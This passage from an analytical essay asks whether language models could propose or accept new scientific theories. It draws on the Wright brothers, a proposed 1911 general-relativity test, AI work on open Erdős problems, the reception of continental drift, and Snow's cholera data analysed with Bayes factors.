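*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) compared theories that scientists and language models built about how people discuss race and gender inequality. The models were quicker to abandon their first theories when they saw new data, and their theories predicted the results better on two of the four tasks. But according to the paper, the models may have written a new answer each time instead of revising a belief. A model that changes its answer so easily might have accepted Galileo's observations,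 then returned to Ptolemy's system after reading a textbook that taught it.

### The Wright brothers and beliefs ahead of the data

Felin and Holweg argue more broadly that new knowledge often begins with what they call a data-belief asymmetry, in which someone believes a claim more strongly than the existing evidence supports. Their main example is powered flight, which inventors had failed to achieve for centuries. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly, so a flying machine with a person aboard was impossible. The astronomer Simon Newcomb was similarly dismissive in 1901. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in a flying accident in 1896, and Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of a crowd nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903.

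Felin and Holweg conclude, "No rational Bayesian should have believed in heavier-than-air flight." The Wrights believed in it anyway, divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and built a wind tunnel to produce data that nobody had. Their measurements showed that some of Lilienthal's figures overestimated lift. Felin and Holweg argue that a system which matches its beliefs to existing data would never have started this work.

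The failures were weaker evidence than this account suggests. Suppose any one early design had a 99% chance of failing if powered flight was possible, and a 100% chance if it wasn't. A hundred independent failures then give a Bayes factor of 0.99^100, or about 0.37, which is only 1.45 bits of evidence against the possibility of flight. LeConte's argument from birds also depended on the assumption that an engine couldn't deliver much more power for its weight than a bird's muscles. A Bayesian in 1900 could reasonably have considered powered flight quite likely in the long run and still bet against each new machine.

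People can also test a theory without believing it. An experiment with a 2% chance of success is worth running if success would be worth more than 50 times the cost. A system could give flight a low probability and still recommend building the wind tunnel. Felin and Holweg are more convincing when they argue that existing data don't determine which experiment to run. LeConte looked at the weight of birds, while the Wrights looked at how birds position their wings in a turn. Neither could have used a prior over theories of flight to decide what to look at.

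They admit that they chose their example opportunistically, because the belief turned out to be right. They also say it is hard to know in advance whether a belief is delusional or just ahead of its time. This is as hard for people as for language models. Many inventors of perpetual-motion machines also held on to their beliefs in the face of the evidence.

Rosco Hunter's *A Review of "Theory Is All You Need"* replied to an earlier version of the paper in April 2024. Hunter argues that a model can hold contrarian beliefs if the prompt gives it a suitable personality. When Hunter asked Claude 3 Sonnet whether an ordinary table is conscious, it answered no. When the prompt described it as a creative scientist who develops theories to justify unexpected phenomena, it suggested that tables might have some rudimentary awareness. Hunter also argues that an experiment is a sequence of actions, much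 as a text is a sequence of words, so a model that learns to predict the next word could also learn to predict the next action. But Hunter agrees with Felin and Holweg that a model which can't act on its environment can't produce new knowledge about it.

The table example shows that a prompt can get a model to state unorthodox ideas. This is useful for proposing theories but much less so for ranking them. If a contrarian prompt multiplies the odds of every unpopular claim by 100, Galileo's theory gains 6.6 bits, but so do astrology and the claim that tables are conscious.

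### Finding general relativity from 1911

Galileo's theory was already in print in 1633, so that thought experiment is about how a model ranks existing theories. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company Google DeepMind, has suggested a test of whether a model can propose a new one. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, a February 2026 report, he would "train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911" and see whether it could independently arrive at a breakthrough like general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis said that a system that could do this would be AGI (artificial general intelligence). In another interview, he asked whether a system could have invented the game of Go rather than just play it at world-champion level, and said that current systems were still far from that kind of inventiveness.

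The training data of a model with a 1911 cutoff could include special relativity and the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but not the equations of general relativity, which nobody had yet written down. If the model worked them out, that would be strong evidence that it could propose theories, as long as no later physics had leaked into its training data. A failure would be much harder to interpret, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too, and Einstein needed another four years.

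The result would also depend on how many attempts the model got and what feedback it received. Suppose reaching the theory takes ten steps and the model has a one-in-four chance of getting each step right. It would get all ten right about once in a million attempts. If it could check each step before moving on, it would need about 40 tries at single steps on average. A physicist working towards a new theory may have no way to check the intermediate steps for years.

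Even after a million attempts, someone would still have to pick out the correct theory. A model can be good at proposing theories and bad at ranking them, or the reverse, so Hassabis's test would reveal little about how heavily a 1911 model would penalize general relativity once someone had stated it. Researchers have begun to try smaller tests of this kind with historical models such as GPT-1900.

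In his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, gives a reason to expect such models to fail. He says that he was an excellent student but became a mediocre researcher because he found it hard to question what he had learned. He thinks developers are building models with the same weakness, "yes-men on servers", because the standard tests consist of difficult questions with known answers and companies want obedient assistants. A breakthrough, he argues, requires someone to ask, "What if everyone is wrong about this?" His main example is Copernicus, who proposed that the Earth orbits the Sun "despite all his training dataset".

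Copernicus is a less clear-cut example than Wolf suggests. *Towards Strong AI* points out that the Greek astronomer Aristarchus of Samos had proposed a Sun-centred system in antiquity. The basic idea was already in the literature when Copernicus developed it into a detailed mathematical theory. Much of his achievement was to take seriously a possibility that nearly everyone else had rejected, and a good ranking system could help with that.

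Wolf is also less pessimistic than Felin and Holweg about what could change. They trace the problem to prediction from past data, which is how language models learn. Wolf attributes much of it to what developers reward, so he thinks different rewards might produce models that question their training. He suggests testing this by giving a model a recent discovery that it couldn't have learned about and seeing whether it starts asking the right questions.

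### Open problems in mathematics

Felin and Holweg wrote that a language model is "not able to generate new knowledge or solve new problems", apart from random flukes. They were describing the systems of their time and left open what later ones might do. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) similarly claims that any apparent planning or backtracking within a single pass through a model only repeats patterns in the training data. Results from 2026 make the strong version of this view hard to defend.

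Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains an online catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose ones he considered significant and difficult. To solve a problem, a model has to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. Each of five models got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four solved none.

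Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups. It solved five problems in total, at a cost of more than $220,000. It solved one in all six attempts and another in all four, so these were unlikely to be flukes. The models had no internet access, and nobody knew a solution to any of the problems before the models' training data ended, so they couldn't have memorized one. Two of the five solutions were disproofs, so Astra could refute conjectures as well as prove them. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. OpenAI had solved many of them in a single release of over 700 proofs that month.

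At least one AI proof also made a connection that mathematicians had missed. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and that related techniques solved other important problems within days. Wolf's 2025 complaint that models hadn't produced new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts is now out of date.

The output could contain something new even if we call all this a recombination of the training data, a description that would also fit much of human mathematics.

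Solving an open problem is still different from changing a theory, partly because somebody has already stated the problem. The newsletter writer thezvi observes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the barrier to a result is often just asking the right question. OpenAI had given Astra a list of open problems, and other models then obtained at least one of the same results. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) accepts that AI has already made highly significant contributions to mathematics, but notes that mathematical results differ in importance. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that none of Astra's ten results had been peer reviewed, and that although Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, a mathematician still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters.

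A biased prior also matters less in Epoch AI's test than it did in Galileo's case, because a valid proof settles the question however improbable the result seemed beforehand. A model with a badly biased prior could still do well on the test if it kept searching. Galileo had no such proof, and until astronomers could measure the shift of the stars, anyone who chose between Brahe and Copernicus had to rely partly on a prior.

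A mathematical proof also starts from definitions and axioms that mathematicians already accept. General relativity replaced the force of gravity with the curvature of spacetime, and nobody in 1911 could have listed a proof of that as an open problem.

In the same essay, Wolf predicted that models would soon find a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but said that this wouldn't be a paradigm shift. Fortune (2025) later reported that he considers inventing Go a bigger challenge than mastering it. In mathematics, he would be more impressed by a model that connected unrelated fields and so proposed a new area of research. The proof that Quanta Magazine describes made an unexpected connection, and mathematics benefited from it within days, but a mathematician posed the question it answered.

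## Continental drift in the literature of 1912 to 1968

Felin and Holweg had to imagine the output of a model trained on the literature of 1633. Continental drift is easier to check, because the journals, textbooks and conference volumes survive and historians have studied them closely. A model's prior for drift would have depended on its training cutoff, and perhaps just as much on which countries' geologists were included in its training data.

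### The case in print by 1930

Evidence had already weakened the established theory when Wegener challenged it. Nineteenth-century geologists thought mountains formed because the Earth shrank as it cooled, wrinkling its crust like the skin of a drying apple. In her essay *Continental Drift*, the historian Naomi Oreskes describes three findings that refuted this contraction theory in the early twentieth century. Mapping in the Alps and the Appalachians showed that folding had shortened the rock layers by hundreds of miles, far more than shrinkage could explain. Gravity measurements showed that mountains float on denser material below (the principle of isostasy), so a continent couldn't sink and become ocean floor. And physicists discovered that radioactivity heats the Earth from within.

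Fossils still suggested that there had once been land where there is now ocean. The extinct plant *Glossopteris*, for example, occurs in rocks of the same period in South America, Africa, India, Australia and Antarctica. European geologists had supposed that a huge continent once linked these places and later sank, but isostasy seemed to rule out such sinking. Wegener proposed that the continents had once touched and then moved apart, which explained the fossils without requiring a continent to sink.

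His best evidence was probably the traces of ancient ice. Glaciers leave jumbled boulders and scratched bedrock, and geologists had found such traces, about 300 million years old, in South Africa, South America, India and Australia. Krill (2011), in *The Chicanery of the Isthmian Links Model*, explains that these were hard to account for if the continents had never moved. Some of the ice would have lain near the equator at sea level, and some had flowed onto the land from what is now ocean. In the same period, coal plants and corals grew in Greenland and other northern areas, as if the climate there were tropical. The puzzle largely disappears if the southern continents once formed a single mass around the South Pole and the northern lands lay much closer to the equator.

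The weak point of Wegener's theory was the force that moved the continents. He relied mainly on a slight push away from the poles and a westward drag. Reginald Daly of Harvard suggested instead that continents slide downhill over a glassy layer, and the Irish geologist John Joly suggested that radioactive heat periodically melts the rock beneath them. The British geologist Arthur Holmes came closest to the modern answer. In a calculation reproduced in Krill (2011), *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969*, Holmes assumed that the rock beneath the crust produces only 1/700 as much radioactive heat as basalt does. Even then, volcanoes couldn't carry the heat away, so he concluded that the rock must be circulating. Rising currents would split continents and form new ocean floor in the gap, while old floor sank in front of the moving continents. He put the speed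 at about five centimetres a year.

In 1927 Holmes offered this idea to Charles Schuchert, a Yale palaeontologist and an editor of the *American Journal of Science*, who declined it. A brief summary appeared in Britain in 1928, and the full paper came out in Glasgow only in 1931. Wegener mentioned convection as a possible cause in the 1929 German edition of his book. So the training data for a model with a cutoff at the end of 1930 would include a good deal about mechanisms that don't work and very little about the one that geologists now accept. The cutoff of talkie, an existing historical model, falls during this debate.

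### The symposium volume of 1928

The American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium on drift in New York in 1926. The resulting book, *Theory of Continental Drift*, by van Waterschoot van der Gracht, Willis and colleagues, appeared in 1928. Historians commonly say that the symposium turned American geologists against Wegener. Newman (1995), in *American Intransigence*, argues that the meeting mattered little compared with the book, and that two articles published in 1932 completed the theory's rejection.

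The book is a good test of the idea that a model's prior follows the amount of text on each side. Judging by the abstracts, which Krill reprints, seven of the fourteen contributors opposed drift, five supported some version of it and two were in between. All seven opponents worked in the United States. Three of the five supporters worked in Europe, and a fourth, the editor Willem van Waterschoot van der Gracht, was a Dutchman at an American oil company. But the opponents filled only 80 of the 226 pages, and one of them, Edward Berry of Johns Hopkins, dismissed the theory in three. The supporters filled 137 pages, largely because the editor wrote 105 himself.

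A model that weighted opinions by word count would therefore have learned to lean towards drift from this book. Felin and Holweg assume that the orthodox view also takes up most of the text, but in a dispute it may not, because supporters of a new theory have more to explain.

A model that drew on the opponents' writing would have learned something different. Chester Longwell of Yale explained that geologists were testing the hypothesis "with exceptional severity" because accepting it would mean giving up long-held theories. He was describing a low prior, and a reasonable one, but he didn't specify how much evidence would be enough to overcome it.

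### What the critics got right

Geologists were right to give Wegener's complete account a low probability, because several of the objections to it were sound. Longwell pointed out that geophysicists knew of only tiny horizontal forces acting on the continents, and the forces Wegener preferred were indeed far too weak. Wegener was also wrong that the mountains of western America had crumpled up as the continents ploughed through the ocean floor. He overestimated some of the continents' speeds, especially Greenland's, and hoped that astronomers would confirm drift by direct measurement. According to Oreskes, the plates move at 3 to 10 centimetres a year, much too slowly for the methods of the 1920s to detect.

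The lack of a known force was a much weaker objection to the bare claim that continents had moved, because geologists already accepted other events without knowing what caused them. Van der Gracht made this point in 1928 with the example of the Alps, where huge sheets of rock have slid over one another. Geologists had once denied that this was possible, then accepted that it had happened, and they still couldn't explain how. They also didn't know what caused the ice ages, which nobody doubted had happened.

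Other objections contradicted each other. Bailey Willis of Stanford argued that a split would have deformed the coasts of Africa and South America so badly that they would no longer match, and he concluded from their close match that no split had happened. Rollin Chamberlin of Chicago objected that the American continents fit against the Old World "very badly indeed". A reader who accepted both arguments would have counted the coastlines against drift whether they matched or not.

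Some of the measurements cited against drift were also poor. In *The Hypothesis of Continental Displacement*, Schuchert (1928) found gaps of up to 1,500 miles in Wegener's reconstruction. He also quoted an earlier critic's figure of 1,200 miles for the mismatch between mountain ranges in Argentina and South Africa, although his own test on a globe had given no more than 350 miles, as Krill notes. Schuchert thought he had dealt drift a "crushing blow" by describing a belt of sedimentary rock in Brazil that seemed to have no continuation in Africa, but geologists later found the continuation.

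In his own short paper in the volume, Wegener noted that several American geologists had reported glacial deposits near Boston and in Oklahoma, Kansas and Colorado, from a time when his map put those places in the tropics. He wrote that if the deposits really were glacial, they flatly contradicted his theory, and he asked Americans to look again. Krill reports that none of them turned out to be evidence of glaciation in that period. A careful judge should have given Wegener credit for this prediction, but only once the fieldwork was done, and the result could not have been in the training data of a 1930 model.

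Krill is a useful but partisan source. He writes that he went looking for cover-ups in the history of drift and found them, and he attributes much of the American rejection to a deliberate campaign by Schuchert. His long quotations from the period support the claim that Schuchert handled evidence unfairly, but they are weaker support for Krill's guesses about motive.

### American, British and South African writing

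*The Rejection of Continental Drift* (Oreskes, 1999) describes American earth scientists as united in opposition and their European colleagues as receptive. "United" is a little strong, given Daly and the American geologist Frank Taylor, who had his own theory of sliding continents, and Britain had fierce critics of drift. But the difference between American and European opinion was large enough to matter for a training corpus.

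One of the three reasons Oreskes gives for the hostility in America is that geologists there believed in weighing several hypotheses against one another, and they thought Wegener had settled on his theory first and collected evidence afterwards. Another is that drift seemed to threaten the principle that the present is the key to the past, because it made today's arrangement of continents just one of many.

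The remaining reason for rejecting drift concerned isostasy, the way the crust floats. George Airy held that the crust is thicker under mountains, while John Pratt held that it differs in density. The American geodesists John Hayford and William Bowie assumed Pratt's version and predicted gravity across the United States very precisely. Continental drift would squeeze the crust and thicken it in places, which contradicts Pratt's version, so American geologists, who kept that version, rejected drift. But the success of Hayford and Bowie's calculations had mainly shown that the crust floats, which Airy's version also implies. The geologists had become almost certain of an auxiliary assumption that the evidence had barely tested against its rival.

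Pellegrini (2019) shows that historians still disagree about why geologists resisted continental drift. Some think the techniques to test it properly didn't exist yet, while Newman blames American chauvinism. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* offers the simpler explanation that few North American geologists worked on the Southern Hemisphere, so drift addressed questions they weren't studying.

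The regional difference is clearest in textbooks. According to Krill, in 1929 the leading American textbook, *Physical Geology*, called the cause of mountain folding "one of the great mysteries of science" and mentioned only briefly that some geologists thought whole continents had shifted. The index of the 1932 edition lists the continental-drift hypothesis on page 406, but the term doesn't appear on that page. In 1933, *Historical Geology*, by Schuchert and his Yale colleague Carl Dunbar, mentioned drift once, in passing, and called it speculation.

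In Britain, the *Textbook of Geology* by Philip Lake and Robert Rastall introduced drift in a cautious paragraph in 1927. By 1941 Rastall had expanded this to a page and written that nobody could any longer dismiss the theory as the fantasy of a few cranks. Holmes gave drift the final chapter of his 1944 textbook. In South Africa, Samuel Shand's popular introduction of 1933 also ended with a chapter on drifting continents. Shand considered the evidence overwhelming but wrote that the forces Wegener proposed couldn't be the right ones. Shand, a Scot, had taught in South Africa since 1911, and the ancient glacial deposits he described most fully were South African.

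The language of the literature would also have mattered. *To Reconcile Historical Geology with Isostasy* notes that the third edition of Wegener's book reached American geologists in an English translation of 1924. The fourth edition, with its remarks on convection, did not appear in English until 1966, and the book on ancient climates that Wegener wrote with Wladimir Köppen was not available in English during the debate. A model trained only on English would have learned Wegener's own case mainly from one outdated edition and his short paper in the 1928 volume, and otherwise from what his supporters and critics wrote about him.

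### Land bridges and the literature of 1955

In 1932 Schuchert and Willis published a pair of articles that, according to Newman, finally defeated drift in America. They proposed that narrow strips of land, like the Isthmus of Panama, had once connected the southern continents and later sunk. Many geologists accepted these isthmuses even though, as Oreskes notes, the only evidence for them was the fossils they were meant to explain.

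Schuchert and Willis did not actually agree about the land bridges. Krill shows that Schuchert wanted wide bridges of continental rock, which isostasy wouldn't allow to sink, while Willis wanted narrow ridges of ocean-floor rock, which could sink. But a narrow ridge couldn't have carried the rivers that freshwater fish needed to get from Europe to North America, and Schuchert's own textbook argued for a wide bridge there. Neither article discussed the North Atlantic. Willis also had to explain the ancient ice, which he attributed to redirected ocean currents and to mountains in a part of India that geologists considered flat and stable.

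Geologists could propose a land bridge wherever the fossils required one, so land bridges weakened the fossil evidence for drift without refuting it. Each additional bridge was an additional assumption, but a prior learned from the literature might hardly have penalized it, as with the planet Vulcan.

The South African geologist Alexander du Toit replied in 1937 with *Our Wandering Continents*, the fullest case for drift since Wegener's. He matched the geology of South Africa and South America in detail and reported that fieldwork had confirmed several of his predictions. Oreskes says the book had little impact in North America. George Gaylord Simpson, the leading vertebrate palaeontologist in the United States, was among those who answered it there. In a 1943 article, he claimed that palaeontologists almost unanimously opposed drift.

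Simpson's article contains a persuasive but flawed statistical argument against drift. He compared how many kinds of animal different places have in common. Of the mammal species now living in Ohio, 65% also live in Nebraska, 500 miles away. Of the known reptile species from the Triassic period in South America, none also occur in South Africa. This seemed to show that the two continents had been far apart. The Australian geologist Warren Carey, whom Krill quotes, later objected that zoologists have an almost complete list of Ohio's mammals, while the list of Triassic reptiles was probably less than 1% complete. If collectors have found a random 1% of the species on each of two continents, even identical faunas would share only about 1% of their known species. Finding no shared species in a short list is therefore about as likely under either theory, and the Bayes factor is close to 1. A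 model that took its likelihoods from Simpson would have counted this result heavily against drift.

The first results from palaeomagnetism, the study of magnetism in old rocks, also appeared in the 1950s. Many rocks record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as they form, which shows where the magnetic pole was relative to them. British groups under Patrick Blackett and Keith Runcorn found that the rocks had moved relative to the poles. But rocks from a single continent cannot show whether the continent or the pole moved, and geophysicists at first preferred to think that the pole had.

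Comparing rocks from two continents can show whether the continents moved or only the pole did. If only the pole had moved, European and American rocks of the same age should indicate the same pole position. They consistently indicated different ones, and *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* explains that the difference disappeared if the two continents had once been joined. This convinced Runcorn of drift but not most geologists, who were unfamiliar with the technique and could see that its specialists were still arguing. Oreskes dates the comparative evidence for drift from India and Australia to the late 1950s, so a model with a 1955 cutoff would have missed most of it.

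The penalty on drift was probably largest in American writing of the 1940s and early 1950s. The evidence had improved since 1930, because du Toit had published his comparison of the continents and Holmes had published a workable mechanism. But proposed isthmuses between the continents had weakened the fossil evidence, Simpson, an influential authority, had opposed drift, and the main textbooks barely acknowledged the dispute. In 1944 Longwell invited specialists to publish criticisms of drift, and Willis responded with an article that called it a fairy tale. One geologist who studied at Harvard in the late 1940s remembered his professors ignoring or ridiculing the idea. A model trained on this literature might well have given drift a lower probability in 1955 than in 1930, even though a careful judge would have raised it.

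In British writing, the penalty against drift was probably modest by 1955 and shrinking. A model trained only on South African geology might have had no penalty, or even a preference for drift. Nobody has trained such models, so these are estimates from what geologists wrote. They suggest that the prior a model learned from the literature of 1955 would have depended on which country's literature it was trained on.

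### Magnetic stripes and the literature of 1968

In the early 1960s the American geologist Harry Hess revived the idea that convection moves the continents. He proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges, moves outwards and sinks at deep trenches. Geophysicists had found that the Earth's magnetic field sometimes reverses, so that a compass needle would point south instead of north. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain and Lawrence Morley in Canada independently combined the two ideas into a prediction.

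If rock forms at a ridge and spreads to both sides, it should record reversals of the Earth's magnetic field as parallel stripes. If each side moves two centimetres a year, a million years between reversals would leave a stripe 20 kilometres wide on each side. The sequence of wide and narrow stripes should be mirrored across the ridge and match the dates of reversals recorded by lava on land. Fixed continents and an old, motionless sea floor gave no reason to expect this pattern. The United States Navy had funded surveys of the sea floor since the Second World War, which had already produced a large amount of magnetic data. By 1966, Oreskes writes, these data had confirmed the prediction.

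The stripes removed the penalty because they were a new kind of evidence. Another matching fossil would have met the same objections as the earlier ones, but no land bridge could explain a magnetic pattern on the sea floor. The argument also didn't depend on judging how similar two fossils or rock formations were. In 1967 and 1968, Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, and Jason Morgan at Princeton, showed that the crust's movements fit a simple geometry of rigid pieces rotating on a sphere. This theory, called plate tectonics, was the unifying theory of the earth sciences by the early 1970s.

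Opinion changed within a few years. When researchers met in New York in November 1966 to discuss the new findings, geologists were still generally divided into two camps, according to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union. Science News' *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance* quotes the magazine's April 1967 description of drift as a theory "often considered amusing but rarely important" that seemed about to cause a revolution. In August 1967, 114 scientists, most of them from the United States, Great Britain and Canada, met at Gander in Newfoundland. According to *Geology along the North Atlantic*, they informally concluded that the geology on the two sides of the ocean didn't prove drift, but that most of it supported the hypothesis.

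Europe was not always ahead in accepting plate tectonics. The European Geosciences Union quotes a geologist who studied at ETH Zürich in the late 1960s and remembers having no course on the subject. His professor of Alpine geology found the theory interesting but believed it didn't work for the Alps.

Krill also tried to count who was on each side over the whole period. He lists more than 60 authors who published in favour of fixed continents and more than 60 in favour of moving ones, and found only one, Amadeus Grabau, who switched sides in print. The list isn't a survey, since it includes people who wrote about land bridges before Wegener's theory existed and puts the French geologist Émile Haug on both sides under the same dates. Krill's own book also includes other changes of position, since Simpson conceded in 1970 and the two big American textbooks switched in 1969. But he plausibly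 explains the rarity of such switches by saying that scientists who regret a position tend to stop writing about it and move on to another subject.

A model trained on text up to the end of 1968 would have had very few retractions of the articles against drift in its training data, and the papers on magnetic stripes were a small part of half a century's writing. Geologists changed their minds quickly because they gave a few new measurements more weight than the older literature. A model that mostly went by the amount of text on each side would have taken much longer to accept drift.

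## Germ theory in the medical literature of the nineteenth century

Doctors arguing about cholera had strong measurements by 1855, whereas geologists had to wait until the 1960s for measurements that could decide between drifting and fixed continents. In 1855 the London doctor John Snow published a count of cholera deaths by water supplier. The government's scientific committee kept its own theory, although one of its members had helped to get the data collected. Training data drawn from the medical literature up to the end of 1855 would have included both Snow's numbers and the committee's reasons for rejecting his conclusion.

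### The case for bad air

Miasma theory held that rotting organic matter gives off vapours (miasmas) that cause disease. Tulodziecki (2016), in *Structural realism beyond physics*, describes it as a cluster of related views that had become detailed and specific by the middle of the century. William Farr, who compiled the national death statistics, had one of the most developed versions. He supposed that each epidemic disease had its own "zymotic material", a kind of chemical ferment that travelled through the air. He thought this material became more virulent where it met miasma from local filth. Weather, overcrowding and people's constitutions also helped determine who fell ill, in his view.

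Miasma theory explained why some diseases are seasonal, why prisons and crowded slums suffered most, why cholera appeared where nobody could trace an infected visitor, and why quarantines had failed to stop it. Contagionism, the view that the sick pass a disease directly to the healthy, had trouble explaining all of these. Miasma theory also led to some good policies. Sanitary reformers wanted to get rid of sewage, damp and overcrowding because they thought these caused epidemics. *A Rivalry of Foulness* (Paneth, Vinten-Johansen and colleagues, 1998) quotes a public health official who argued in 1927 that the campaign against filth had also been remarkably effective in securing clean water.

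Farr's best result concerned height. If miasma rises from riverside mud and thins out as it rises, cholera should kill fewer people on higher ground. Farr checked this against the London deaths of 1849, grouping districts by their height above the Thames:

| Height of district (feet) | Cholera deaths per 10,000 people | Farr's series |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 102 | 102 |
| 20–40 | 65 | 51 |
| 40–60 | 34 | 34 |
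| 60–80 | 27 | 26 |
| 80–100 | 22 | 20 |
| 100 | 17 | 17 |

The series divides 102 by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Hampstead, at about 350 feet, would be the eighteenth step. The rule gives about 6 deaths per 10,000 there, and Farr counted 7. He then tested the relation on smaller sub-districts, where it held again, and the health officer of Liverpool reported that it held in that city too.

Snow thought that low-lying districts had more cholera because their water was dirtier. He pointed out that cholera had hit several of the highest towns in the country hard, while prisons and hospitals on low ground in London that had their own deep wells had nearly escaped it. Later epidemics didn't follow Farr's law. But Tulodziecki argues that differences in water supply explain only a fraction of the law's success, and that a careful judge in 1852 should have counted it in favour of miasma theory.

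Tulodziecki also credits the theory with Farr's forecast about rinderpest, a cattle disease that reached Britain in 1865. A prominent member of parliament warned of a calamity, but Farr predicted that the outbreak would soon peak and decline, and it did. Tulodziecki argues that such predictions depended on the theory, because nobody would have had a reason to collect and analyze Farr's data without it. This shows that the theory was useful, but it is weaker evidence of its truth. An epidemic of living germs also declines as it runs out of animals to infect, so the forecast hardly favours either theory.

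### Several claims called germ theory

"Germ theory" covers several claims that doctors accepted at different times. They had long agreed that smallpox and syphilis pass from person to person. Farr accepted that different diseases have their own specific causes, but he thought of them as chemical ferments. Claiming that the causes are alive was a further step, and claiming that a particular microbe causes cholera and spreads through drinking water was another.

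In 1847 the Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis concluded that doctors at the Vienna General Hospital were carrying matter from the corpses they dissected to women in labour, and he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution. Deaths from childbed fever in his clinic fell from roughly one mother in ten to one or two in a hundred. Many colleagues still rejected his explanation. They thought the disease had many causes, including the state of the air, so they could attribute the improvement to something else. Semmelweis blamed decaying animal matter rather than a living organism. His figures were therefore strong evidence that hand-washing saves lives, but much weaker evidence that microbes cause childbed fever.

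A prior for "germ theory" learned from the texts of 1850 would mix several claims. The penalty could be small for the claim that dirty water makes cholera worse and very large for the claim that people catch cholera by swallowing a living organism.

### Two water companies

Snow argued from 1849 that cholera is a disease of the gut. He thought people caught it by swallowing something from the evacuations of earlier patients, and that this then multiplied inside them.

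He could test this in South London, where the Southwark and Vauxhall Company and the Lambeth Company had laid pipes down the same streets, and neighbouring houses often bought their water from different companies. Southwark and Vauxhall took its water from the Thames at Battersea, where the river contained London's sewage. After the epidemic of 1849, Lambeth had moved its intake upstream to Thames Ditton, which the sewage did not reach.

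When cholera returned in 1854, Snow set out to find the water supplier of every house where someone had caught a fatal case. Many residents didn't know who supplied them, so he tested the water for salt, of which Southwark and Vauxhall's contained about 40 times as much. A colleague covered some of the sub-districts that only Southwark and Vauxhall served, for the first four weeks, and Snow estimated the next three weeks there from the same proportions. In *On the mode of communication of cholera* (1855), he reported these totals for the first seven weeks:

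| Company | Houses | Cholera deaths | Deaths per 10,000 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwark and Vauxhall | 40,046 | 1,263 | 315 |
| Lambeth | 26,107 | 98 | 37 |

### The Bayes factor in Snow's table

Suppose first that the water supply makes no difference, so that every house has the same risk. Southwark and Vauxhall supplied 60.5% of the houses, so each of the 1,361 deaths has a probability of 0.605 of falling in one of them. The actual share was 92.8%. A hypothesis that predicted exactly this share would beat equal risk by

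1,263 × log2(0.928/0.605) + 98 × log2(0.072/0.395) ≈ 538 bits

This comparison is slightly biased against the equal-risk hypothesis, because nobody predicted the 92.8% share in advance. A fairer alternative is that the supply matters, with every share from 0 to 100% equally probable beforehand. Averaging over these shares reduces the evidence against equal risk by about six bits, to 532 bits, or a Bayes factor of roughly 10^160.

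The calculation treats the deaths as independent, but people in one household could infect each other. If deaths always came in pairs, there would be half as many independent events and about 264 bits of evidence. Clusters of ten would still leave about 50 bits, enough to turn a prior of one in a billion into odds of nearly a million to one in favour.

Geography is a more serious problem, because 738 of the 1,263 Southwark and Vauxhall deaths occurred in sub-districts that only this company served. Many of these were low-lying and close to the river, where Farr's law also predicted high mortality. In the 16 sub-districts that both companies served, there were 525 deaths among Southwark and Vauxhall's customers and 94 among the other company's. Snow didn't know how many houses each company supplied there, but the population estimates in his book imply that Southwark and Vauxhall served slightly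 less than half the people. Assuming an even split, these deaths alone give more than 230 bits of evidence against equal risk, or over 110 if they came in pairs.

The change in cholera deaths between epidemics also counts against an explanation based on elevation. From 1849 to 1854, deaths rose by 9% in the sub-districts served only by the Southwark and Vauxhall Company, and fell by 35% in those also served by the Lambeth Company. Elevation had not changed over that period, but Lambeth's water had become cleaner.

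A flaw in the inquiry could have affected all the deaths at once. As with the biased police line-up, a 1% chance of such a flaw would limit Snow's count to 6.6 bits of evidence. But district registrars collected the figures for the next seven weeks and found nearly five times as many deaths per house among Southwark and Vauxhall's customers. In 1856 the Board of Health's medical officer, John Simon, published results very similar to Snow's. Two inquiries with independent 1% chances of such a flaw could together supply 13 bits, enough to bring a prior of one in 10,000 to even odds. The claim that filthy water affects cholera deaths was never that improbable to Victorian doctors, who already blamed filth for many diseases.

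Koch and Denike claimed in 2006 that Snow's follow-up paper of 1856 contained conceptual mistakes. Coleman replies in *Re-Evaluating John Snow's 1856 South London Study* (2020) that they misread it. Coleman's *A Modern Statistical Re-Analysis of John Snow's 1854 South London 'Grand Experiment'* (2020) compares changes over time and treats the mixed water supply as a form of randomization. It supports Snow's claim that water was the main causal factor.

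### Why the table didn't settle the dispute

Doctors accepted part of what the table showed. Snow reported that by the end of 1854 nearly all the medical periodicals had admitted that water influenced cholera deaths. Many doctors still didn't believe that the water contained the specific cause of the disease. They thought dirty water was a predisposing cause, which weakened people so that something else, perhaps in the air, could make them ill.

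The government's General Board of Health took a similar view. In 1855 its Committee for Scientific Inquiries, whose five members included Farr and Simon, considered Snow's claim that a contaminated pump had caused an especially violent outbreak around Broad Street in Soho. The committee wrote, "After careful inquiry, we see no reason to adopt this belief". It didn't think anyone had shown that the pump was contaminated, or that people who drank from it suffered more than their neighbours. It concluded that the distribution of cholera in London as a whole depended less on water than on air.

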